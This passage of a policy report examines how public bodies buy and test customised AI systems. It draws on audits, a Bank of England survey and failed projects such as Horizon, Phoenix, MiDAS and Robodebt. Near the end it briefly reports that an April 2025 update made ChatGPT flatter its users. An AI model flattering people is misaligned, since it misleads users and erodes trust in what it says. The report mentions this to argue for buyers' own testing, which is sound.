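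Officials and MPs disagree about whether it is clear who should fix this. In evidence published by UK Parliament, an official said that the Cabinet Office is responsible for procurement policy and commercial training, which the official called "a very clear accountability", while DSIT is responsible for digital strategy. Civil Service World's *Government 'lacks capability' to address longstanding digital procurement issues* quotes the Public Accounts Committee's finding that it was "not yet clear who is ultimately responsible" for improving digital purchasing. Both views can be right, because each task has an owner, but both owners may be partly at fault when a department buys a bad system. According to Computer Weekly, the Cabinet Office accepted that government could do much more to plan for its digital buying needs.

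### A comparison with banks

Banks and insurers know much less about the AI they buy than about the AI they build, even though they have more money for experts than most public bodies and their regulators expect them to manage the risks of outside suppliers. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority, 24% of respondents relied on deep knowledge of bought systems, compared with 77% for systems built in-house.

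According to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the *Financial Times*, 81% relied mainly on assurances from the supplier. Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026) reports that outside suppliers provide 53% of the systems that firms consider most important.

Only about 100 firms completed the full questionnaire. Even if they were a random sample, the true value of the 24% figure could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 33%. The 53-point gap is too large to be due to chance, but part of it might be due to self-assessment, because people tend to think they understand what they made. A firm may also describe an assistant as built in-house when it runs on a model rented from a developer, so some of the 77% could be confident about a system without ever having examined its most important component.

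Firms seem to cope partly by limiting what the software may do. Although 80% of respondents had deployed AI agents, only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. A hospital could sensibly do the same, since an assistant needs less trust if it can't send letters.

Banks also have trouble with updates. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record members of the group, which advises the Bank on AI, discussing how little control firms may have over vendors' changes, "often at short notice". If a bank struggles to get notice from its supplier, a single hospital buying through an integrator will probably do no better. But nobody has put the survey's question to hospitals or councils. Asking NHS trusts whether they rely on deep knowledge or on the supplier's word would cost little and would help fill that gap.

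### Foundation models or older software

None of these studies isolates customized foundation models, and several barely touch on them.

| Source | Evidence | Period | Kind of technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | 19 interviews in 7 US cities | December 2023 to June 2024 | Mixed, from ChatGPT to gunshot detectors |
| GAO | 13 acquisitions, 44 contracts and agreements | Signed September 2018 to February 2025 | Mixed, with some generative AI |
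| Federation of American Scientists | Provisions of state contracts | Published June 2026 | AI in general |
| Good Law Project | Keyword search of contract data | July 2024 to autumn 2026 | Anything described as AI, including training |
| Science, Innovation and Technology Committee | Hearings and written evidence | Published June 2026 | Digital technology in general |
| National Audit Office | Audits of government programmes | Published January 2025 | Digital technology in general |
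| Bank of England | Survey of about 100 financial firms | 2026 | AI in general |

The bank survey probably also mixes foundation models with other kinds of AI. In the previous edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), foundation models made up 17% of firms' uses of AI. Every contract in GAO's sample predates OMB's purchasing memoranda of April 2025, so the audit describes the problems those rules were meant to solve and can't show whether they worked.

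Some findings about older software apply readily to language models. Auditors and interviewers in both countries, using different methods, found that buyers lack technical experts and settle their requirements too late. Language models make both problems worse because their faults are harder to specify and they change more often. Officials running some of the most sophisticated systems in GAO's sample also told GAO that the quality of a vendor's services affects results more than the quality of the algorithm does.

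Leaders at Veterans Affairs complained to GAO that an ordinary contract can take two years to award, by which time the product is no longer new, while the National Audit Office thinks that teams hurry. Both can be true, because market research and approvals take up most of the two years, and a buyer can finish both without testing the product. Even a large test takes weeks at most if software scores most of the cases, so an agency could shorten its approvals considerably and still have time to run one.

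The largest gap in these studies is that none counts how many buyers retested a service after a developer replaced the model or an integrator reworded the prompt. Experiments suggest that behaviour can shift unnoticed after either change.

### Whether sharing the work helps

Small buyers can't each hire a team of testers, so nearly everyone who studies the problem recommends that they share resources. In the United States, the GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments, publishes a fact sheet for vendors to fill out and contract terms that let the buyer monitor and audit a system. Most of the cities interviewed planned to adopt parts of this material. It gave officials better questions to ask, but vendors could still refuse to answer, and it did not help with purchases made without a tender or a negotiated contract.

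GSA tests leading models on its USAi platform against a fixed set of tasks and tracks the results over time. Officials told GAO that this helps them judge whether a new version is worth its price, which is often much higher. This is a sensible use of a central test, but no published results show that agencies using the platform chose better models or had fewer failures.

Agencies also share less than they are supposed to. OMB wants them to pool what they learn about buying AI in an online repository run by GSA. All four agencies whose purchases GAO examined, including GSA, said they weren't ready to contribute because their policies didn't require staff to record lessons from AI purchases. They accepted GAO's recommendation to change this. GAO also reported in May 2026 that the Small Business Administration had not consistently published required information about how it uses AI and how it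 bought it.

The best evidence that outside help makes a difference is modest and came about somewhat by accident. After their interviews, Johnson and colleagues sent city staff educational material on questions they had raised. Several cities then joined networks of other governments, revised their purchasing or adopted new AI policies, and the researchers believe these conversations often prompted the change. However, they are judging their own influence, and a new policy does not show that a system behaves better. A fairer trial would give shared tests and advice to some buyers before others, then compare the faults that appear in their services.

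Hospitals could share test cases more easily than test results. Trusts could learn little from another trust's clean result, because their prompts and records differ. If ten trusts each wrote 300 cases, however, each could run all 3,000 on its own assistant, enough to support a claim about a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The trusts would also have to keep the cases away from suppliers, as OMB advises for federal tests.

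## Failed government IT projects

Judges, auditors and inquiries have reconstructed what happened in four older projects that went badly wrong: the Post Office's Horizon accounting system in Britain, Canada's Phoenix pay system, Indiana's welfare contract with IBM, and Michigan's MiDAS unemployment system. In each, a public body depended on software that a supplier had built or adapted for it, though none of the projects used a foundation model. People inside the supplier or the public body had good evidence of trouble long before anyone was held accountable. Indiana's was the only case in which a court ordered the main supplier to pay the government damages.

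### Horizon

Horizon keeps the accounts of Post Office branches, many of which are run by mostly self-employed subpostmasters. At the end of each trading period, Horizon calculates how much cash and stock a branch should hold. When a branch held less, the Post Office generally expected the subpostmaster to make up the difference, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting. Courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 people between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*.

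The fullest account of the Horizon software comes from a civil suit that 555 subpostmasters brought against the Post Office. In *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”*, the High Court judge, Fraser (2019), says Horizon began as a joint project with the government's welfare department, which later withdrew. ICL, which Fujitsu then absorbed, designed and ran the system. The Post Office introduced it in 2000, kept adding services for hundreds of client organisations, and moved it online in 2010, mainly to save money.

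Some of these changes caused new faults, including two that subpostmasters, not testers, found. In January 2004 a fix for one problem made Horizon double the value of cheques that a subpostmaster declared. In October 2005 a change to how Horizon handled postage left an old quantity on the screen, which could multiply the next item in the sale. A subpostmaster reported this on 4 November, and Fujitsu released a fix two weeks later. A second report arrived in December because Fujitsu had failed to apply the fix to one group of branches.

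Fujitsu kept a file on each reported incident and a log of known errors for its support staff. In February 2006 one of its engineers wrote that a problem "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". Fujitsu staff sometimes closed an incident as user error even though the file showed that user error was not the cause. They also debated whether to tell the Post Office or subpostmasters about certain faults. Fujitsu disclosed about 5,000 more entries from the error log in September 2019, after the trial had ended.

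The Post Office could not diagnose faults itself, so it relied on Fujitsu to establish whether a bug had caused a shortfall. The only record of the keys pressed in a branch was in audit data that Fujitsu held and could charge for retrieving. Fraser thought it obvious common sense to consult this data, whatever the cost, before suspending or dismissing a subpostmaster.

Fujitsu staff could also insert, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. An inserted transaction could look as though the subpostmaster had made it. There were no logs of this access before 2009, and until July 2015 the logs recorded only when someone had signed in and out. Records for 2009 to 2019 show 2,175 instances of one of the most powerful kinds of access, or about one per working day. Ernst & Young auditors criticised the controls in 2011. Fujitsu tried to hide these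 powers from the court until shortly before the trial, and may not have fully disclosed them to the Post Office either.

That does not excuse the Post Office, whose managers had their own warnings. On 1 July 2016 its chief executive, Paula Vennells, asked for a report on a blogger's detailed criticisms of Horizon. A senior colleague ordered an urgent review, then told staff the same day to stop work on it. The same month, managers told the board that the organisation's IT was "not fit for purpose", while the Post Office's lawyers were telling the subpostmasters that human error or dishonesty was the most likely cause of the shortfalls.

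The judge, Fraser, concluded that the original Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that the robustness of the first online version was questionable. The Post Office's expert accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs that had left lasting errors in branch accounts. Fraser found a material risk that Horizon had caused shortfalls like the claimants', which undermined the Post Office's claim that this was extremely unlikely, but he did not decide what had caused each claimant's shortfall. He accepted that the version in use since 2017 was much better.

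### The presumption that computers work

English evidence law made it harder for subpostmasters to defend themselves. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets out the history. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer's record to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. Parliament repealed the section in 1999, on the Law Commission's advice. Since 2000 the criminal courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it may not have been, in which case the side relying on the record must prove that it was.

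In Horizon cases, much of that evidence was in Fujitsu's files. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* says that defendants in general are unlikely to get such evidence without access to the system. But the presumption that computers work correctly does not fully explain what went wrong, because prosecutors already had a duty to disclose material that might help the defence, and in many Horizon cases they failed to do so. Restoring section 69 would not by itself ensure that prosecutors disclose a supplier's error logs.

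The ministry asked for views on reform in January 2025 and proposed that the reform cover AI-generated evidence. One of its examples was automated reporting from handheld devices on which hospital staff record their contact with patients. The presumption was still in place in March 2026, when Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) recorded peers pressing for its removal. It also records that Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, had left a meeting with the minister expecting her to change the rules of criminal procedure instead of the statute.

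### Who has answered for Horizon

The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024. The public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. Williams found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or at least should have known that the original Horizon could produce errors (reproduced in Jones, 2025, *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry Report vol 1*). He also referred to "wholly unacceptable behaviour" by individuals and by both the Post Office and Fujitsu as institutions (quoted in TechMarketView, 2025).

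That volume mostly concerns the harm people suffered and their compensation. Five further volumes cover who did what in detail. In July, Williams (2026) said in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that he was still some months from finishing them, would publish them together, and had begun sending warnings to those he intends to criticise. By the end of November, the police investigation had focused on 15 suspects, according to headlines collected by NewsNow's *Horizon Scandal News*.

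The public has paid for most of the redress for the Horizon scandal, which had reached about £1.628 billion by June 2026, according to government figures cited in BTW Media's *Fujitsu Horizon and the supplier record behind a public accounting scandal*. When the first volume of the inquiry's report appeared, Fujitsu (2025) repeated its apology and said it was discussing a contribution with the government. The Morning Star's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* reports that almost a year later a committee of MPs was still urging the company to make an immediate interim payment. A court may yet rule on Fujitsu's liability. Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026* reports that the former subpostmaster Lee Castleton is suing both Fujitsu and the Post Office for millions of pounds.

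The Post Office has also found Horizon hard to replace. In June 2026 it had still not signed part of the contract for a replacement, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon software replacement contract* (2026).

### Phoenix

In 2009 the Canadian government decided to replace its 40-year-old payroll system and move much of its pay work to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. It chose PeopleSoft, a commercial product, and in 2011 hired IBM to adapt it. Most of the work was customization, because the adapted system, Phoenix, had to pay about 290,000 people in 101 departments and agencies under some 80,000 pay rules.

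According to the Auditor General of Canada's report *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), IBM estimated in 2012 that the system would cost C$274 million, but the approved budget was C$155 million. The executives running the project worked with IBM to remove or postpone functions and compress the schedule rather than ask for more money. One function they removed was the processing of retroactive pay, which a government needs whenever it settles a wage agreement late.

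They also cancelled a pilot of Phoenix in a single department, and they never tested the whole system as staff would use it. The department had meanwhile replaced about 1,200 pay advisers across government with roughly 550 staff in Miramichi, counting on Phoenix to make the work more efficient. When it switched Phoenix on in February and April 2016, it had no working system to fall back on.

The executives in charge of Phoenix knew of serious weaknesses before the launch but did not report them fully to the deputy minister, the department's most senior civil servant. He had no independent assessment of whether the system was ready, so he depended on the executives, who had a budget and deadline to meet. The Auditor General called the project an "incomprehensible failure" of management and oversight.

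An earlier audit, *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017), found that by June 2017 the government owed underpaid staff C$228 million, and other staff owed it C$295 million in overpayments. In a sample of employees, 62% had received incorrect pay at least once in the previous financial year. In 2018 a Senate committee reported that the unplanned costs could reach C$2.2 billion by 2023.

Phoenix's causes became public faster than Horizon's, about two years after launch, partly because the victims were civil servants with payslips and unions. Accountability was still limited. Ministers apologised, and the government later gave many employees extra leave or cash as compensation. IBM kept its contract, and the government paid it much more to help repair the system. An Auditor General examines the government's conduct, not the supplier's, so the audits leave IBM's share of the blame largely unexplored. Based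 on the evidence they contain, the government made the worst decisions when it cut functions and tests and accepted the resulting system.

### Indiana and IBM

In December 2006 Indiana signed a ten-year contract with IBM, worth about $1.3 billion, to modernise how people applied for food stamps, health coverage for the poor and cash assistance. Before then, applicants had mostly dealt with a caseworker at a county office. IBM and its subcontractors introduced call centres, online applications and a central store of scanned documents. State employees still made the final eligibility decisions.

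The new system started in 12 counties in October 2007 and reached 59 of the state's 92 by the following May. People complained of lost documents, long phone waits and wrongful refusals. IBM blamed part of the trouble on the recession and on floods in 2008, which had increased applications. State officials knew about the problems from their own monitoring and demanded a corrective plan in 2009. They cancelled the contract that October, less than three years into its term, and the two sides then sued each other.

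The contract set performance indicators, such as the share of applications processed on time, and IBM faced financial deductions when it missed them. It also set out policy objectives, including accurate and timely decisions for people who qualified for help. The state could end the contract for cause if IBM's breaches were material, and the central question in the litigation was how a court should decide whether they were.

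In 2012 the trial judge, David Dreyer, ruled that IBM had not committed a material breach and awarded it about $52 million, though he remarked that "neither party deserves to win this case." He accepted that IBM had missed some indicators, but he gave weight to the improvements it was making and the benefits the state had received.

Indiana's Supreme Court disagreed in 2016. It held that when a contract states how to assess whether a breach is material, that standard takes priority over the courts' general rules. This contract required an assessment of the agreement as a whole, so both the indicators and the policy objectives counted. IBM had repeatedly missed timeliness indicators and fallen short of the objectives, and together these failures were material. In 2017 another trial judge assessed the state's damages at $128 million. IBM owed about $78 million after the court subtracted fees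 that the state still owed the company. The appeals ended in 2019, ten years after the cancellation.

This dispute is the closest of the four to the problem of writing a contract for an AI model's behaviour. For example, a contract might require an integrator's assistant to flag a missing medication record in 98% of a hospital's test cases. The assistant could pass every month but, in daily use, often report a stopped drug as current when two notes contradict each other, which the test cases don't cover. If the contract contains only the score, the integrator has a strong argument that it has done everything it promised. The hospital has a case like Indiana's if the contract also states that letters must give the family doctor a reliable account of the patient's medicines, and that this purpose counts when judging a breach.

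A statement of purpose alone would not adequately replace the benchmark score. Two courts spent years considering whether IBM's work had served the contract's aims, even with monthly figures to refer to. An aim such as "safe and helpful answers" would be harder to judge. The hospital should include both the purpose and the benchmark in the contract, state that passing the benchmark does not excuse a known failure to serve the purpose, and name a few failures that count as material on their own, such as sending a letter that no doctor has signed.

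A supplier can argue that a deduction for a missed score is the agreed price of that failure, so the buyer has already received its remedy and cannot also terminate the contract. The contract should therefore let the buyer terminate after a set number of missed scores, perhaps three in six months, regardless of any deductions it has taken.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013, at a cost of about $47 million, to replace a 30-year-old mainframe. FAST Enterprises supplied and configured the main software, the analytics company SAS worked on fraud detection, and CSG Government Solutions helped manage the project.

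The agency set up MiDAS to look for discrepancies between claimants' and employers' reports. When it found one, it sent the claimant a short questionnaire, often to an online account the person had stopped checking after the benefits ended. If no answer arrived within about ten days, the system could issue a finding of fraud without human review. It could also spread the quarterly wages an employer reported evenly over the weeks, which made some people appear to have earned money while out of work. After a finding of fraud, the agency demanded the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times their value, and collected by seizing tax refunds and garnishing wages.

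After claimants sued and federal officials intervened, the agency stopped the automatic findings in 2015 and began reviewing old cases. The results, which became public in 2017, were extraordinary:

| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Share wrong | Wrong findings, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,000 |
| Software with some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | 10,000 |

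The error rate was lower in cases with human involvement, but the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure how much the staff helped. Even with a person involved, almost half of the accusations were wrong. Nobody seems to have measured the error rate before the agency began accusing people. Checking a sample of 50 findings by hand would have taken an afternoon or two and would have been enough to reveal an 85% error rate.

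The claimants' lawsuits had mixed results. In 2019 a federal appeals court refused to dismiss claims against agency officials, ruling that people have a clear right to notice and a hearing before the state takes their money. That suit also named the contractors, but by 2023 it had largely failed. In a separate suit against the agency itself, the Michigan Supreme Court held in 2022, by four votes to three, that people could seek damages from the state for a breach of the state constitution. Later that year, nine years after the launch, the agency agreed to a $20 million settlement at the expense of Michigan's taxpayers.

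Contractors in such a case defend themselves partly by arguing that they configured what the agency asked for. The argument has some force, because the agency had chosen the questionnaire, the deadline and the rule that silence meant fraud. It would apply equally to an integrator that, at an official's request, set a benefit office's assistant to treat unanswered messages as refusals.

### Robodebt

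Australia's Robodebt scheme mainly provides a contrast to these cases. From 2015 the government used tax records to look for welfare recipients who had under-reported their earnings. The software divided a person's annual income by 26 and treated the result as their earnings for each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight all year. If they had truthfully reported no earnings while on benefits, the government could bill them for a supposed overpayment.

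The software did the division correctly, but the policy was unlawful, and lawyers inside the responsible department had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way would need new legislation. The government conceded a test case in November 2019 and a year later agreed to a settlement worth about A$1.8 billion in refunds, cancelled debts and compensation. In 2023 a royal commission, the most powerful kind of Australian public inquiry, condemned the scheme as "neither fair nor legal". Testing the software against its specification would not have found the fault, because the specification itself was wrong. A hospital could make the same kind of mistake by instructing its assistant to move every patient who misses one message to the back of the queue.

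### The cases compared

| | Horizon | Phoenix | Indiana | MiDAS | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the government acquired | Accounting system that Fujitsu ran | Commercial pay software that IBM adapted | Welfare service that IBM ran | Commercial software that contractors configured | Mostly its own system |
| What changed | Years of additions and fixes | Functions cut to fit the budget | Caseworkers gave way to call centres | Software issued fraud findings alone | Averaging replaced checks with employers |
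| Who tested | Fujitsu; users found many faults | The department, incompletely; pilot cancelled | State and IBM, during a fast rollout | Nobody seems to have checked accuracy before launch | A legal check mattered more than testing |
| Who knew early | Fujitsu support staff; some Post Office managers | Project executives | State and IBM | Claimants and their lawyers | Department's lawyers |
| Who has answered | Post Office and taxpayers; Fujitsu only in part | Ministers and taxpayers | IBM, in damages | The state, by settlement | The government |
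| Time to a public reckoning | 19 years from launch to judgment | 2 years from launch to audit | 10 years from cancellation to last appeal | 9 years from launch to settlement | 4 years to the government's concession |

The times are only a rough guide because they measure different things. Accountability came fastest where an independent body could demand documents or where the government conceded. People who had to prove their own cases against a well-funded opponent waited longest. Lord Beamish estimated, in a debate recorded by Parallel Parliament, that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million of public money on its defence.

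### What carries over to foundation models

Horizon's clearest lesson is that a buyer needs access to its supplier's records of faults. An integrator that sells the same assistant to 20 trusts will hear about failures at all of them, while each trust will normally hear only about its own. The contract should give the hospital the integrator's full list of known problems, updated as staff add to it, and the stored record of any disputed letter at no extra charge. A buyer that has to pay for a record that could clear somebody has a reason not to look at it. Fujitsu's sign-in logs are a warning that these records must also show what was changed. A log that shows when the integrator opened the system prompt, but not the old and new wording, would be of little use to an investigator.

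Phoenix's lesson about acceptance tests applies almost unchanged to customized models. Recent audits and interviews found that public buyers still settle their requirements late and lack technical staff, and a budget that is too small puts the same pressure on testing. A trust could easily drop the Korean test messages or the month's trial on one ward to launch before winter. The person who signs off the test should not be the one who promised the launch date, and the testers should report the results directly to the trust's board.

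People also trusted the output too readily in every case, though for different reasons. Horizon's designers deliberately left out a button for disputing a figure. A subpostmaster had to accept the figure, at least provisionally, to open for the next trading period, and could object only by telephoning a helpline. The Post Office then treated this acceptance as agreement. A hospital could create similar evidence against its own doctors if pressing "approve" were the only way to send a letter on a busy night. The screen should let staff reject a draft and record why, and the trust should count how often they do.

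Michigan's figures, like the *Bridges* ruling, add to the doubts about relying on a person to catch errors. A doctor who knows the patient is better placed to do so than a clerk with a list of flagged claims, so the 44% figure does not predict the rate for discharge letters. The trust can measure how often its doctors miss errors by adding a few drafts with known errors to the queue, with a pharmacist ready to stop any that get through.

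### Where the analogy fails

Horizon's code changed only when somebody changed it, so its error log could list the steps for reproducing a fault, such as entering certain exchange rates, starting the counter and pressing update to produce the wrong figure. Intermittent faults were harder to trace, but they also had a cause in the code that an engineer could in principle find and remove. A language model may leave out a stopped drug in 4 out of 100 runs on the same notes, and nobody, including its developer, may be able to identify which part of the model is responsible.

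This makes it harder to prove what went wrong with a particular letter. If the hospital reruns the notes 100 times and gets 96 good drafts, the result supports both the integrator's claim that the system is reliable and the patient's claim that it is defective. The stored record of the original run matters more than any rerun, and a contract needs to specify what failure rate counts as a breach.

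The English presumption fits language models badly for the same reason. A court can sensibly ask whether an accounting system was "operating correctly", because there is a right answer to how much cash a branch should hold. A language model can run exactly as its developer built it and still produce a false statement, so presuming that the computer worked properly would not help a court decide whether the letter was true. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a team of academics who study AI in criminal justice, argued to the ministry that both section 69 and the presumption are out of date for systems whose outputs are probabilities. Baroness Kidron asked in the Lords in March 2026 how courts would handle information that seems plausible but is false.

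The supply chain is different too. Fujitsu changed Horizon for one customer, under contract, and Horizon's chief architect could testify in court. A developer changes its model for millions of users at once, and the hospital usually has no contract with it. The integrator's engineers could testify about their prompt but not about how the developer trained the model, and the developer's liability cap would limit what the integrator could recover.

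A more important difference is that the supplier of a foundation model may not know about a fault. Fujitsu's support staff knew about faults in Horizon, so earlier disclosure of their files could have spared many people a conviction. OpenAI's staff did not realise how much their April 2025 update would make ChatGPT flatter its users. A duty to disclose known errors would have produced a great deal of evidence about Horizon but much less about that update. Buyers of foundation models should therefore put relatively more effort into their own testing, though a supplier's records are still useful.

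This testing is easier than it was for Horizon, because a hospital can rerun its test cases after every change, whereas a subpostmaster could not replay a month's trading on a copy of the system to see whether the shortfall recurred. The hospital has to keep the results for each version, because later improvements don't show that earlier output was reliable. Similarly, Fraser refused to let the Post Office use the quality of the 2017 system to defend the accounts of earlier years.

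The harm also depends on what the public body does with the output. Horizon, MiDAS and Robodebt all fed directly into demands for money, backed by the state's power to punish or collect. An assistant that drafts letters for a doctor to correct is much less dangerous. The systems most comparable to these three are those that flag benefit fraud, rank people for inspection or decide whose message can wait.

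These cases cannot show how often customized foundation models will fail, because auditors and judges study disasters far more than projects that work. They can also mislead about causes. If 9 in 10 failed projects had skipped a pilot, but so had 8 in 10 successful ones, the first figure alone would exaggerate the link between skipping a pilot and failure. To learn how much weak testing raises the risk, researchers would need to choose a sample of government systems before knowing how they turned out, record how each buyer tested its system, and follow them all for several years.
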